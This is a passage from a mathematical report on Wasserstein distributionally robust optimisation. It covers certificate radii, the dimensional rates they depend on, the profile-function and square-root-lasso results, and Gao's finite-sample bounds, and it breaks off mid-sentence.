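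where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $a$, $A$ and $d$. (For $d=2$ a similar inequality holds with an extra logarithm.) Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\rho$ gives the radius

$$\rho_n(\delta)=\begin{cases}\Big(\dfrac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/\max(d,2)}&\text{if }n\ge\log(c_1/\delta)/c_2,\\[8pt]\Big(\dfrac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/a}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

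With this radius, the ball contains $P$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it does, the certificate holds for every loss at once, including the loss $\hat f$ that minimises the worst-case risk. Hence

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f)\;\le\;R(\hat f)\;\le\;R_n^{\rho_n(\delta)}(\hat f)=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R_n^{\rho_n(\delta)}(f).$$

The optimal value of the training problem is therefore an upper bound on the population risk of the model that attains it. The inequality holds for every $f$, so even if training does not find the exact minimiser, the worst-case risk of the model it returns bounds that model's population risk. However, gradient ascent may underestimate the worst-case risk, so the value it computes may not be a valid bound.

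### Convergence as the sample grows

For a fixed $\delta$, the radius tends to zero as $n$ grows. To show that the robust solution converges to the best one, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn let the failure probability $\delta_n$ shrink with $n$, fast enough that the sum of all the $\delta_n$ is finite but slowly enough that $\rho_n(\delta_n)$ still tends to zero. One such choice is $\delta_n=\exp(-\sqrt n)$. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one the ball then fails to contain $P$ for only finitely many $n$. Once the ball contains $P$, the triangle inequality puts every distribution in it within $2\rho_n$ of $P$, so the worst-case risk of an $L$-Lipschitz loss exceeds its true risk by at most $2L\rho_n$.

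The argument extends to losses that are upper semicontinuous in the data and grow at most linearly, because Lipschitz functions can approximate such losses from above. The optimal worst-case risk then converges to $\min_f R(f)$ with probability 1. If the set of parameters is closed and the loss is also lower semicontinuous in the parameters, every limit point of the chosen parameters is optimal.

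The continuity condition matters for classification. Let $P$ put all its mass at 0, and let the loss be 0 at 0 and 1 everywhere on $(0,1]$. Every sample equals 0, so $P_n=P$. But at any positive radius the adversary can move all the mass slightly to the right, so the worst-case risk is 1 for every $n$. A classifier whose decision boundary touches a cluster of identical inputs behaves this way.

### Why the size of the model class does not enter

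Whether the ball contains $P$ depends only on the data, not on the model class. The radius is therefore the same for a linear classifier as for a network with ten million parameters, for which the covering-number bound was uninformative.

A measure of complexity is still present, but it belongs to a different class of functions. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem,

$$W_1(P,P_n)=\sup_{g}\big\{\mathbb E_P[g]-\mathbb E_{P_n}[g]\big\},$$

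where $g$ ranges over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. A bound on $W_1(P,P_n)$ is thus a uniform generalisation bound for every such function on the data space, a class far richer than the losses of any particular model. The size of this class depends on the dimension $d$, which is why $d$ appears in the radius and the number of parameters does not. A flexible model with a steep loss can also pay through the value of its certificate, by up to the penalty $\rho L$.

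The argument depends on using one ball for all models. Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, use a set of sample problems to choose step sizes for an optimisation algorithm. They build the ball around the distribution of the algorithm's trajectories rather than the distribution of the problems. The trajectories depend on the step sizes, so each choice of step sizes has its own ball, and the proof has to cover all of them. The radius therefore contains a term proportional to the number of parameters.

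In classification, containment also requires an adversary who can change labels. Suppose that two classes each make up half of the population, but one makes up 49.8% of the sample. Turning $P_n$ into $P$ then means relabelling at least 0.2% of the mass. If the penalty for relabelling is infinite, $P$ lies outside the ball at any radius. The containment argument therefore fails for Wasserstein DRO with fixed labels, the version comparable to attacks on images, unless the class proportions in the sample and population match exactly. A finite penalty $\kappa$ per unit of relabelled mass adds only about $0.002\,\kappa$ to the order-1 distance here, and this addition shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample grows.

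### Test data from a different distribution

The certificate bounds the average loss under every distribution in the ball, not only under $P$. If the test data come from another distribution $Q$ with $W_1(Q,P_n)\le\rho$, then $\mathbb E_Q[f]\le R_n^\rho(f)$. Ranjan and colleagues draw this conclusion for their algorithms, which may be applied to problems unlike those in the training set.

The distance that counts here runs from the sample to $Q$. Since $P$ itself may lie close to the edge of the ball, even a small shift away from $P$ can lead outside it. A user who wants protection against every shift of size up to $\eta$ from $P$ can add $\eta$ to the radius. By the triangle inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

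$$R^{\eta}(f)\le R_n^{\rho_n(\delta)+\eta}(f)\qquad\text{for all }f\in\mathcal F.$$

The left-hand side is a population robust risk, so this inequality concerns robustness on new data. But the two radii differ by $\rho_n(\delta)$, and the bound is useful only if $\rho_n(\delta)$ is small.

### The price in high dimension

For $d>2$ and a large sample, the radius shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. The exponent comes from comparing $P_n$ with $P$ at many scales. Let the data lie in the cube $[-1,1]^d$, and for each $\ell\ge1$ cut the cube into $2^{d\ell}$ equal cells. Fournier and Guillin, building on work by Dereich, Scheutzow and Schottstedt, bound $W_1(P,P_n)$ by a constant (which depends on $d$) times

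$$\sum_{\ell\ge1}2^{-\ell}\sum_{\text{cells }F}|P_n(F)-P(F)|.$$

The inner sum is at most 2. Each $P_n(F)$ has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{P(F)/n}$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the expected value of the inner sum is also at most $\sqrt{2^{d\ell}/n}$. In one dimension, the coarsest scales contribute most of the total, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$. For $d>2$, the terms grow with $\ell$ until there are about as many cells as samples, and then shrink geometrically. The largest term occurs where $2^{d\ell}\approx n$, so it and the whole sum are of order $2^{-\ell}\approx n^{-1/d}$.

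A better proof could not improve this rate for all distributions. If $P$ is uniform on the cube and the cube is cut into $n$ equal cells, each cell stays empty with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%. Mass for the empty cells must come from samples in other cells, and a fixed share of it must travel a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$. Kuhn and colleagues call the curse of dimensionality fundamental and add that even someone who knew $P$ and could place the $n$ points freely would not achieve a better rate.

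Raising the order $p$ does not make the distance shrink faster. Fournier and Guillin state their rates for the $p$-th power of the distance, which shrinks like $n^{-p/d}$ when $p<d/2$, so the distance itself still shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. (The exponent $p/d$ in Kuhn and colleagues' radius formula for general $p$ also fits the $p$-th power.) For $p>d/2$ the guaranteed rate for the distance is only $n^{-1/(2p)}$, and at infinite order the distance need not shrink.

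The table shows the rate for 50,000 samples, ignoring constants. The last row is for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 coordinates.

| Dimension $d$ | Rate at $n=50{,}000$ | Factor by which $n$ must grow to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 0.70 | about 1 billion |
| 3,072 | 0.996 | $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits |

A thousand times as many images would lower the last rate only from 0.996 to 0.994. Le and Malick therefore describe the radius as almost constant in $n$ when the dimension is high. With the original number of images, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.0045 whatever the dimension.

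The constants do not help if the pixels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and distance is measured in the maximum norm, as in the usual attacks. The images within 0.49 of a given training image then fill at most $0.98^{3072}\approx10^{-27}$ of the cube. Virtually all of $P$ therefore lies further than 0.49 from all 50,000 training images, and a ball that contains $P$ needs a radius of practically 0.49 or more. At that radius and order 1, the adversary can turn 98% of the training images into the same uniform grey image, since every image is within 0.5 of it, and a classifier must give all these copies the same label. With ten equally common classes, every classifier then has a worst-case error of at least 88%, so the certificate is too weak to be useful even though it is valid.

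The rate improves if the data occupy a small part of the space, as real photographs do. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, replace $d$ with an intrinsic dimension of the distribution and show that the rate can change radically as $n$ grows. For instance, if a distribution consists of a few tight clusters, the distance falls quickly until the sample is large enough to resolve the clusters, because up to then each cluster behaves like a single point. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) extends such bounds to unbounded data spaces and also notes that convergence is often much faster for small $n$ than for large $n$.

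This reduces the problem but does not remove it. If photographs had an intrinsic dimension of 30 (an invented figure), the third row of the table would apply, and halving the radius would still take a billion times as much data. To rely on the smaller radius, a user also has to know the intrinsic dimension and the constants, and neither is given with the sample.

### Choosing a smaller radius

Kuhn and colleagues point out that containing the true distribution $P$ is sufficient for the certificate but not necessary, and that the smallest radius for which the certificate holds often shrinks much faster than $n^{-1/d}$. If a loss depends on only one of the 3,072 coordinates, the adversary gains nothing by moving the others. Only the distribution of that one coordinate matters, and its empirical version converges at the one-dimensional rate $n^{-1/2}$. $P$ may lie far outside a ball with a radius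 of that order, but the ball still gives a valid bound for this loss. For suitably smooth classes of losses, radii of roughly this order suffice for the whole class, but the analysis then depends on the class again.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using $\rho_n(\delta)$ in practice. Besides the slack just described, the constants from the proof make the ball larger than it needs to be to contain $P$, and the formula ignores any information about $P$ in the observed data. They recommend setting the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation, which means training at several candidate radii and comparing the models on held-out data. Ranjan and colleagues also choose the radius this way. In their problem, the dimension that governs the rate grows with the square of the number of steps the algorithm takes, and reaches 89 for ten steps. A radius chosen this way usually performs well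 on new data, but the containment theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

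## Radii that shrink like one over the square root of the sample size

A ball that contains $P$ needs a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ because it has to account for every feature of the distribution. A much smaller radius is enough to estimate a few parameters or to bound the risk of one class of losses. Blanchet and co-authors choose the radius from a confidence region for the optimal parameter, while Gao proves a near-certificate for finite samples. Both get radii of order $n^{-1/2}$, but with different guarantees.

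### The profile function

Let a parameter $\theta$ index the losses $f_\theta$, and let $\theta_*$ minimise the population risk. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, ask how far from the sample one must go to find a distribution for which $\theta_*$ is the best choice. Their profile function, written here as a distance, is

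$$S_n(\theta)=\inf\big\{W_p(Q,P_n)\;:\;\theta\text{ minimises the average loss under }Q\big\}.$$

The radius $\delta$ bounds the transport cost $S_n^p$, so it equals $\rho^p$ in the notation of this report. If the loss is convex and differentiable in $\theta$, then $\theta$ is optimal under $Q$ exactly when the gradient $g_\theta(z)=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(z)$ averages to zero under $Q$. The profile function is therefore the minimum transport cost of moving the data so that this average is zero.

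The simplest case is estimating the mean $\theta_*$ of real-valued data with standard deviation $\sigma$, using the loss $(z-\theta)^2$. A distribution $Q$ makes $\theta_*$ optimal if its mean is $\theta_*$, and shifting every sample by the same amount produces such a $Q$ at the smallest Wasserstein distance from the data. Hence $S_n(\theta_*)=|\bar z-\theta_*|$ for every order $p$, where $\bar z$ is the sample mean. By the central limit theorem, this is below $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ in about 95% of samples. The radius chosen in this way is half the width of the textbook 95% confidence interval for the mean.

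The general limit law has the same origin. Take $p=2$ with the Euclidean norm, write $g=g_{\theta_*}$, and let $J(z)$ be the derivative of $g$ with respect to the data. The average of $g$ over the sample, $\bar g_n$, is zero in expectation and of order $n^{-1/2}$. Moving each sample $z_i$ by a small $\Delta_i$ changes it by about $\frac1n\sum_iJ(z_i)\Delta_i$, which has to equal $-\bar g_n$. This is a least-squares problem. Its solution is $\Delta_i=-J(z_i)^\top M^{-1}\bar g_n$ with $M=\mathbb E[JJ^\top]$, up to sampling error in $M$, and the mean squared distance moved is $\bar g_n^\top M^{-1}\bar g_n$. Therefore

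$$n\,S_n(\theta_*)^2\;\Rightarrow\;H^\top M^{-1}H,\qquad H\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\mathbb E[gg^\top]\big),$$

where the arrow means convergence in distribution. Blanchet and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for every order $p\ge1$ and for other norms, and $\sqrt n\,S_n(\theta_*)$ converges in every case. They need $g$ to have a finite variance and a continuous derivative in the data, and $M$ to be invertible. For $p>1$ they add a limit on how fast $J$ grows, and for $p=1$ they assume that the data have a positive density.

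The data dimension $d$ does not appear in the rate because the adversary only has to correct as many numbers as there are parameters, which is a much smaller task than reconstructing all of $P$ from the sample.

Let $\Lambda_n(\rho)$ be the set of all parameters that are optimal for some distribution in the ball of radius $\rho$. It contains $\theta_*$ when $S_n(\theta_*)\le\rho$. Blanchet and colleagues choose $\rho$ as the $1-\alpha$ quantile of $S_n(\theta_*)$, which makes $\Lambda_n(\rho)$ a confidence region for $\theta_*$ with coverage $1-\alpha$. They also show that, for linear and logistic regression, the minimum and maximum in the robust problem can be exchanged, so the Wasserstein DRO estimate lies in $\Lambda_n(\rho)$ too. When the region contains $\theta_*$, the estimate and $\theta_*$ therefore both lie in a set that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$.

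### The square-root lasso

In linear regression the method leads to a known estimator. Suppose $y=\theta_*^\top x+e$, where the error $e$ has mean zero and does not depend on $x$. The loss is the squared residual $(y-\theta^\top x)^2$, the order is 2, and the adversary may change $x$ but not $y$. Moving $x_i$ by $\Delta_i$ changes the residual by at most $\|\theta\|_*\|\Delta_i\|$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square residual rises by at most $\rho\|\theta\|_*$, and the adversary achieves this by moving each input in proportion to its residual. The worst-case risk is thus

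$$R_n^\rho(f_\theta)=\Big(\sqrt{R_n(f_\theta)}+\rho\,\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

If the maximum norm measures distance between inputs, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, $\|\theta\|_1$. Minimising $\sqrt{R_n(f_\theta)}+\rho\|\theta\|_1$ is then the square-root lasso, an established method for regressions with many predictors that sets most coefficients to zero. The ball's radius $\rho$ is the lasso's regularisation parameter, which users normally tune by cross-validation.

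The profile function supplies a value without tuning. Blanchet and colleagues bound its limit from above by a quantity that does not involve $\theta_*$. For normal errors the resulting radius is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}}\;\frac{q_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of $\|Z\|_\infty$ for a normal vector $Z$ with covariance $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$. The variance of the errors cancels, so nobody has to estimate it. If each predictor has a mean square of 1 in the sample, one can replace $q_{1-\alpha}$ by $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)$, with $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function. This grows only like $\sqrt{\log d}$, and the coverage holds as $n\to\infty$ even if $d$ grows much faster than $n$. (The paper prints the leading factor as $\pi/(\pi-2)\approx2.75$, but its own theorem implies the square root, about 1.66. The larger value is also safe.)

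For 300 predictors, 350 samples and $\alpha=5\%$, the formula gives a radius of 0.33. Doubling the number of predictors raises it to 0.35. The containment rate $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.98 for the same sample, before constants. The containment argument fails when the labels are fixed. The formula still works in that case because the profile function requires only some distribution that makes $\theta_*$ optimal, and that distribution can keep the observed values of $y$.

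Blanchet and colleagues simulated a regression with 300 predictors, of which three matter, and an error variance of 100. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each sample size and computed the mean squared error on 10,000 test points:

| Training samples | Square-root lasso, radius from the profile function | Square-root lasso, cross-validation | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 122.6 | 117.3 | 702.7 |
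| 700 | 118.0 | 115.5 | 178.4 |
| 3,500 | 108.4 | 113.8 | 114.8 |
| 10,000 | 106.0 | 112.8 | 107.7 |

The formula does about as well as cross-validation and needs one fit instead of many. On a medical data set with 64 predictors and 142 training samples, the test errors were 0.60 for the formula, 0.57 for cross-validation and 1.38 for least squares. A second simulation with 600 predictors is harder to interpret because several of its test errors are below 100, and no predictor can have an average error that low.

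### What the confidence region covers

The simulations also compared the optimal worst-case risk with the risk of the true parameter, which is 100. The worst-case risk was at least 100 in 96% to 98% of runs, close to the intended 95%. But a certificate bounds the risk of the model that training returns, and with 350 samples that model had a test error of 122.6. Blanchet and colleagues also prove that the optimal worst-case risk is within $C/\sqrt n$ of the lowest attainable risk, with a limiting probability of at least $1-2\alpha$. This result, too, compares the worst-case risk with the risk of the best model rather than the trained one.

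Covering $\theta_*$ does not in general give a certificate. In the example of the mean, the worst-case risk of order 2 at the sample mean is $(s+\rho)^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the sample. The population risk there is at least $\sigma^2$, so the certificate fails whenever $s<\sigma-\rho$. Suppose $z$ is 0 with probability 20/21 and otherwise $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For large $n$, the fluctuation of $s$ around $\sigma$ is approximately normal with standard deviation $\sqrt5\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The radius $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ covers the true mean in 95% of samples, yet the certificate fails in about 19% of them. It fails because the sample underestimates the size of the loss, while the profile function measures only the error in the location of the optimum.

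Blanchet, Murthy and Si extended the analysis from $\theta_*$ to its surroundings in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (2019). They prove a limit law for the whole function $u\mapsto n\,S_n(\theta_*+u/\sqrt n)^2$, which determines the shape of the region as well as its size. In the Euclidean case, let $C$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the population risk at $\theta_*$ and $\hat\theta$ the minimiser of the empirical risk. Near $\hat\theta$, the average gradient on the sample at $\hat\theta+v/\sqrt n$ is about $Cv/\sqrt n$, and the least-squares argument above turns the region into the ellipsoid

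$$\big\{\hat\theta+v/\sqrt n\;:\;(Cv)^\top M^{-1}(Cv)\le\eta\big\},$$

where $\eta$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of $H^\top M^{-1}H$. Other norms give other shapes. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) contains a recipe for computing the region from data. Where no formula for the shape is available, the recipe intersects finitely many half-spaces, which gives a larger region that still covers $\theta_*$ and shrinks at the same rate.

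Apart from the lasso formula, these results hold as $n$ goes to infinity with the dimension fixed, and none of them bounds the coverage error at a given $n$. Gao considers this the main weakness of the approach, since people turn to robust methods when the sample is small relative to the dimension.

### Finite-sample bounds for linear models

In 2019, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani proved a finite-sample bound for linear models. According to Gao, they show for the Wasserstein distance of order 1 that a radius proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, makes the worst-case risk an upper bound on the population risk of every linear model in the class at once. The radius grows linearly with $d$. Le and Malick add that the result assumes parameters bounded away from zero.

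The penalty form of the worst case shows why linear models are easy to handle and small parameters cause difficulty. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, Wasserstein DRO of order 1 adds $\rho\|\theta\|_*$ to the empirical risk. The sampling error of the loss is also roughly proportional to the size of $\theta$, so one radius can cover it for all models. If a proof leaves a small residual $\varepsilon$ that does not shrink with $\theta$, a lower bound $\|\theta\|_*\ge c$ allows the radius to cover it too, because $\varepsilon\le(\varepsilon/c)\|\theta\|_*$. Without such a bound, the penalty can be too small to cover the residual, since it vanishes as $\theta$ approaches 0.

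### Gao's concentration inequality

Gao's main theorem extends the rate to general losses. For $p$ between 1 and 2 and a radius $\rho_n$ of order $n^{-1/2}$, it states that with high probability

$$R(f)\;\le\;R_n^{\rho_n}(f)+\varepsilon_n\qquad\text{for all }f\in\mathcal F,$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$ and both orders ignore logarithms. The theorem assumes a transportation-information inequality. A distribution $P$ satisfies $T_p(\tau)$ if, for every distribution $Q$,

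$$W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,H(Q\,\|\,P)},$$

where $H(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_Q[\log(dQ/dP)]$ is the relative entropy. In words, a distribution that is hard to tell apart from $P$ statistically must also be close to it in transport distance.

The first step concerns a single loss $f$, fixed before the data arrive. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$R_n(f)\;\ge\;\inf\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[f]\;:\;W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau t/n}\Big\}.$$

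The empirical distribution $P_n$ usually lies far outside this small ball around $P$. For a single loss function, however, the average loss under $P_n$ is almost never lower than the lowest average loss among the distributions in the ball.

Gao proves this with exponential moments and transport duality, but a shorter argument gives the same inequality. Fix $s>0$ and let $A$ be the event that the sample is misleading, meaning that $R_n(f)\le R(f)-s$. The distribution of the whole sample conditional on $A$ has relative entropy $\log(1/\Pr[A])$ with respect to the unconditional distribution. For $p=2$, if squared distances are summed over the points, the inequality $T_2(\tau)$ holds for $n$ independent data points with the same constant as for one. We can therefore turn ordinary samples into misleading ones by moving the points a total squared distance of at most $\tau\log(1/\Pr[A])$ on average,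 or $\tau\log(1/\Pr[A])/n$ per point.

Now let $Q$ be the distribution of a point picked at random from a misleading sample. It satisfies

$$W_2(Q,P)^2\le\frac{\tau\log(1/\Pr[A])}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb E_Q[f]\le R(f)-s.$$

If $\Pr[A]$ were at least $e^{-t}$, then $Q$ would lie within $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ of $P$. So if no distribution that close to $P$ lowers the average loss by $s$, the probability of a misleading sample is below $e^{-t}$. The same proof works for $1\le p<2$ with the constant adjusted for $n$ points. Gao notes that his proof relies on this step from one point to $n$, and he leaves other orders open, including the infinite order used in adversarial learning.

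How much the average loss can fall within the small ball depends on the variation of the loss. If $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$, the fall is at most $L_f$ times the radius. For $p=2$ and a gradient with Lipschitz constant $h$, it is at most the radius times the root-mean-square gradient under $P$, written $G_P(f)$, plus a small term. Hence, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$R(f)\le R_n(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}\,L_f\qquad\text{or}\qquad R(f)\le R_n(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}\,G_P(f)+\frac{h\tau t}{n},$$

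under $T_1(\tau)$ and $T_2(\tau)$ respectively. The second bound has the smaller leading term, since a root mean square of slopes cannot exceed the steepest slope, but it needs the stronger assumption.

These bounds contain a penalty, while the theorem is about the worst case over a ball around $P_n$. For $p=1$ the two coincide under the earlier growth condition at infinity. Images with pixels between 0 and 1 do not meet this condition, so only the penalty bound applies to them. Gao uses a newsvendor problem to show that the condition can be relaxed. Overstocking and understocking have different costs per unit, so the loss may not reach its steepest slope at infinity, but multiplying the radius by the ratio of the larger cost to the smaller restores the guarantee. For $p=2$ he must also replace $G_P(f)$ with its empirical counterpart, which requires control of the gradient's fourth moments.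 He accounts for the replacement error by enlarging the radius by a factor of $1+O(n^{-1/2})$, up to logarithms.

### From one loss to a class

Training selects the loss after seeing the data, so the inequality has to hold for the whole class. Gao's first method covers the set of parameters with a grid of spacing $1/n$ and applies the single-loss inequality at each grid point. Rounding to the grid costs a term of order $1/n$. With $k$ parameters, the logarithm of the number of grid points is of order $k\log n$, and the radius becomes

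$$\rho_n=\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(t+\log N)}{n}}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,k\log n}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of grid points. The data dimension has left the exponent, and the number of parameters has entered as a factor. For a small model this is a very good exchange. For the network with ten million parameters and 50,000 images, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 14, as in the covering-number bound for ordinary training.

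His second method uses localised Rademacher complexity. An ordinary Rademacher bound charges every loss for the complexity of the entire class, including its steepest members. Here the allowance $\rho\,L_f$ is itself smaller for flatter losses, so the complexity should be measured separately at each level of variation. Let $\psi_n(r)$ bound the expected Rademacher complexity of all losses with squared variation at most $r$, together with scaled-down copies of steeper ones. Gao assumes that $\psi_n(r)$ grows no faster than $\sqrt r$ and takes the point $r_n^*$ where $\psi_n(r)=r$. For order 1, his radius and residual are

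$$\rho_n=2\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}+\sqrt{4r_n^*+\frac2n},\qquad\varepsilon_n=4r_n^*+\frac2n,$$

and the probability of failure is at most $e^{-t}$ times a factor of order $\log n$. If $\psi_n(r)=\sqrt{Kr/n}$ for some constant $K$, then $r_n^*=K/n$ and the rates are those of the theorem.

Linear classifiers with Euclidean distance satisfy this with $K=\mathbb E\|x\|^2$, so neither $d$ nor the number of parameters appears explicitly, in contrast to the linear dependence in the 2019 bound. The dimension can still enter through the size of the data. For colour images with 3,072 independent pixels, uniform between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square length of an image is 32. With 50,000 images, $\|\theta\|\le1$ and the hinge loss, Gao's constants give a radius of about 1.95 and a residual of 0.08 at 95% confidence. A Wasserstein ball under this distance would need a radius above 20 to contain $P$, because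 almost every new image is more than 20 away from every training image. The smaller radius is still substantial, because it adds $1.95\,\|\theta\|$ to the average loss, which is small only if an image has to move much further than 2 to change the classifier's score by 1.

### Which distributions qualify

The condition $T_1(\tau)$ holds for some $\tau$ exactly when $\mathbb E[\exp(a\|z\|^2)]$ is finite for some $a>0$, meaning that the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. This requirement is somewhat stronger than the light-tail condition of the containment theorem. Every distribution on a set of diameter $D$ satisfies $T_1(\tau)$ with $\tau=2D^2$.

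$T_2$ is a much stronger condition. Distributions with a strongly log-concave density, such as the normal, satisfy it, and so do certain mixtures whose components overlap sufficiently. Bounded data need not satisfy it. Let $P$ put half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let $Q$ be $P$ with a small share $s$ of the total mass moved from one point to the other. The relative entropy is about $2s^2$ while $W_2(Q,P)=\sqrt s$, so for any $\tau$ the inequality fails once $s$ is small enough. It also fails whenever a gap separates two parts of the data, as with the well-separated classes in Li and Li's construction.

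The conclusion of the theorem fails in this example as well. Suppose the loss is smooth, equal to 0 up to 0.4 and equal to 1 from 0.6 onwards. Its gradient is zero at every data point, but the empirical risk is the share of the sample at 1, which differs from one half by order $n^{-1/2}$. An adversary of order 2 must move mass a distance of at least 0.4 to increase the loss, so the worst case exceeds the empirical risk by at most $\rho^2/0.4^2$. When $\rho$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$, this excess and the residual are both of order $1/n$. For large $n$, the bound is therefore false in nearly half of all samples.

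If changing a label has infinite transport cost, any $Q$ with slightly different class proportions is infinitely far from $P$, however small its relative entropy, so even $T_1$ fails. Gao's examples for linear models and neural networks fix the labels and assume the inequality for the inputs only. This is valid for linear classification, because the loss depends on $x$ and $y=\pm1$ only through the product $yx$, so $yx$ can be treated as the data point. For regression, the stated result cannot be right in general. With the absolute loss $|\theta^\top x-y|$ and $\theta=0$, the penalty is zero and the bound allows an error of order $1/n$, but the sample average of $|y|$ differs from its expectation by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$. Making the transport cost of changing $y$ finite fixes this, because the loss then has a positive Lipschitz constant even at $\theta=0$.

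### Gradient penalties for a two-layer network

Gao applies the order-2 theory to a network with one hidden layer, $W_2\phi(W_1x)$, trained with a penalty on the root-mean-square gradient. The rows of $W_1$ are orthonormal, the norm of $W_2$ is bounded, and the activation $\phi$ and the loss have Lipschitz gradients, which excludes rectified linear units. With $m$ hidden units, the penalty coefficient is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. The displayed bound for the network omits the term $4r_n^*$ from his general result; with that term included, the residual is of order $m/n$. The number of weights in $W_1$ does not appear in either rate.

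The constants are less favourable because the bound contains $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the smallest slope of the loss, as a function of the network's output, over all inputs and all permitted weights. The logistic loss has a positive $\eta$ on bounded data, but it is very flat where the network is confident and correct. If some permitted network assigns an input's correct label a probability of 99.995%, then $\eta$ is at most about $4.5\times10^{-5}$ and $1/\eta^2$ is nearly 500 million. Even with a single hidden unit, 50,000 samples and every other constant equal to 1, $r_n^*$ is then around 19,000. The example also fixes the labels, and since a network's loss doesn't generally depend on $yx$ alone, the proof needs an additional allowance for chance variation in the class proportions. The example shows how the rate could extend to networks, but it gives no usable number for a network that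 classifies confidently.

### Whether a small radius improves the trained model

None of these results shows that Wasserstein DRO finds a better model than ordinary training. With a fixed number of parameters, smooth losses and a large sample, a short calculation suggests the opposite. At order 2 the robust objective is approximately $R_n(f_\theta)+\rho\,G(f_\theta)$, with $G$ the root-mean-square gradient on the sample. Let $\rho=c/\sqrt n$. The errors of the two estimates, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, then behave like

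$$N\ \text{ for ordinary training},\qquad N-c\,b\ \text{ for Wasserstein DRO},$$

where $N$ is a normal vector with mean zero and $b=C^{-1}\nabla_\theta G_P(f_{\theta_*})$ is a fixed shift. The excess risk over the best model is quadratic in the error. Its expected value, multiplied by $n$, is therefore larger for Wasserstein DRO by $\tfrac12c^2\,b^\top Cb$, which is never negative.

Henry Lam proved a much more general version in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021). Under smoothness conditions, the leading term of the excess risk of any data-driven procedure is second-order stochastically dominated by that of ordinary training. Ordinary training therefore does at least as well on average, to leading order, under any increasing convex penalty on excess risk. In the calculation above, this follows from symmetry. Since $N$ and $-N$ have the same distribution,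 the errors $N-cb$ and $N+cb$ give the same distribution of excess risk, and the average of a convex function's values at $N-cb$ and $N+cb$ is at least its value at $N$.

Lam's theorem does not contradict Gao's, because it compares the models that the methods select, while Gao's certificate bounds the risk of the selected model.

It also describes a large-sample limit that many applications never approach. In the regression with 300 predictors and 350 samples, the standard large-sample formula $\sigma^2d/n$ predicts an excess error of 86 for least squares. The measured excess was about 600, and that of the square-root lasso was about 23. The lasso is not a smooth case either, because its penalty has a kink wherever a true coefficient is zero, and 297 of the 300 were zero. For finite samples, Gao bounds the excess risk of the robust model by $\rho_n$ times the variation of the best model,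 plus the sampling error of that model's loss and terms of order $1/n$. This bound is of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is weaker than the $1/n$ that ordinary training achieves in the smooth limit, but for classes with a small localised complexity it does not require many more samples than parameters. It favours Wasserstein DRO when some low-risk model also has a loss that varies little with the data.

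## Exact upper bounds and the conditions they need

Unlike Gao's bound, which has a residual $\varepsilon_n$, an exact bound has no residual, so with high probability the certificate $R(f)\le R_n^\rho(f)$ holds for every loss in the class. The containment argument gives exact bounds, but with a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$. Azizian and colleagues, and later Le and Malick, proved exact bounds whose rate does not slow as the data dimension grows.

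The empirical risk of a fixed loss falls below its population risk in roughly half of all samples. For an exact bound, the adversary must be able to make up that shortfall for every loss in the class by moving data alone. If a loss barely responds to changes in the data, the adversary can raise the risk only slightly, and most of the conditions below rule out such losses.

### Smooth losses

Azizian and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance of order 2 with the Euclidean metric. They assume that the data space is convex and compact, and that the support of $P$ lies at a positive distance from the boundary of that space. The losses must be twice differentiable, with derivatives that are bounded and Lipschitz uniformly over the class, and the mean squared gradient $\mathbb E_P\|\nabla f\|^2$ must be bounded below by a positive constant over the class. At any given positive distance from its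 nearest maximiser, each loss must be below its maximum by at least some amount that is the same for the whole class. Near a maximiser, each loss must decrease at least quadratically with distance.

Under these assumptions the exact bound holds if

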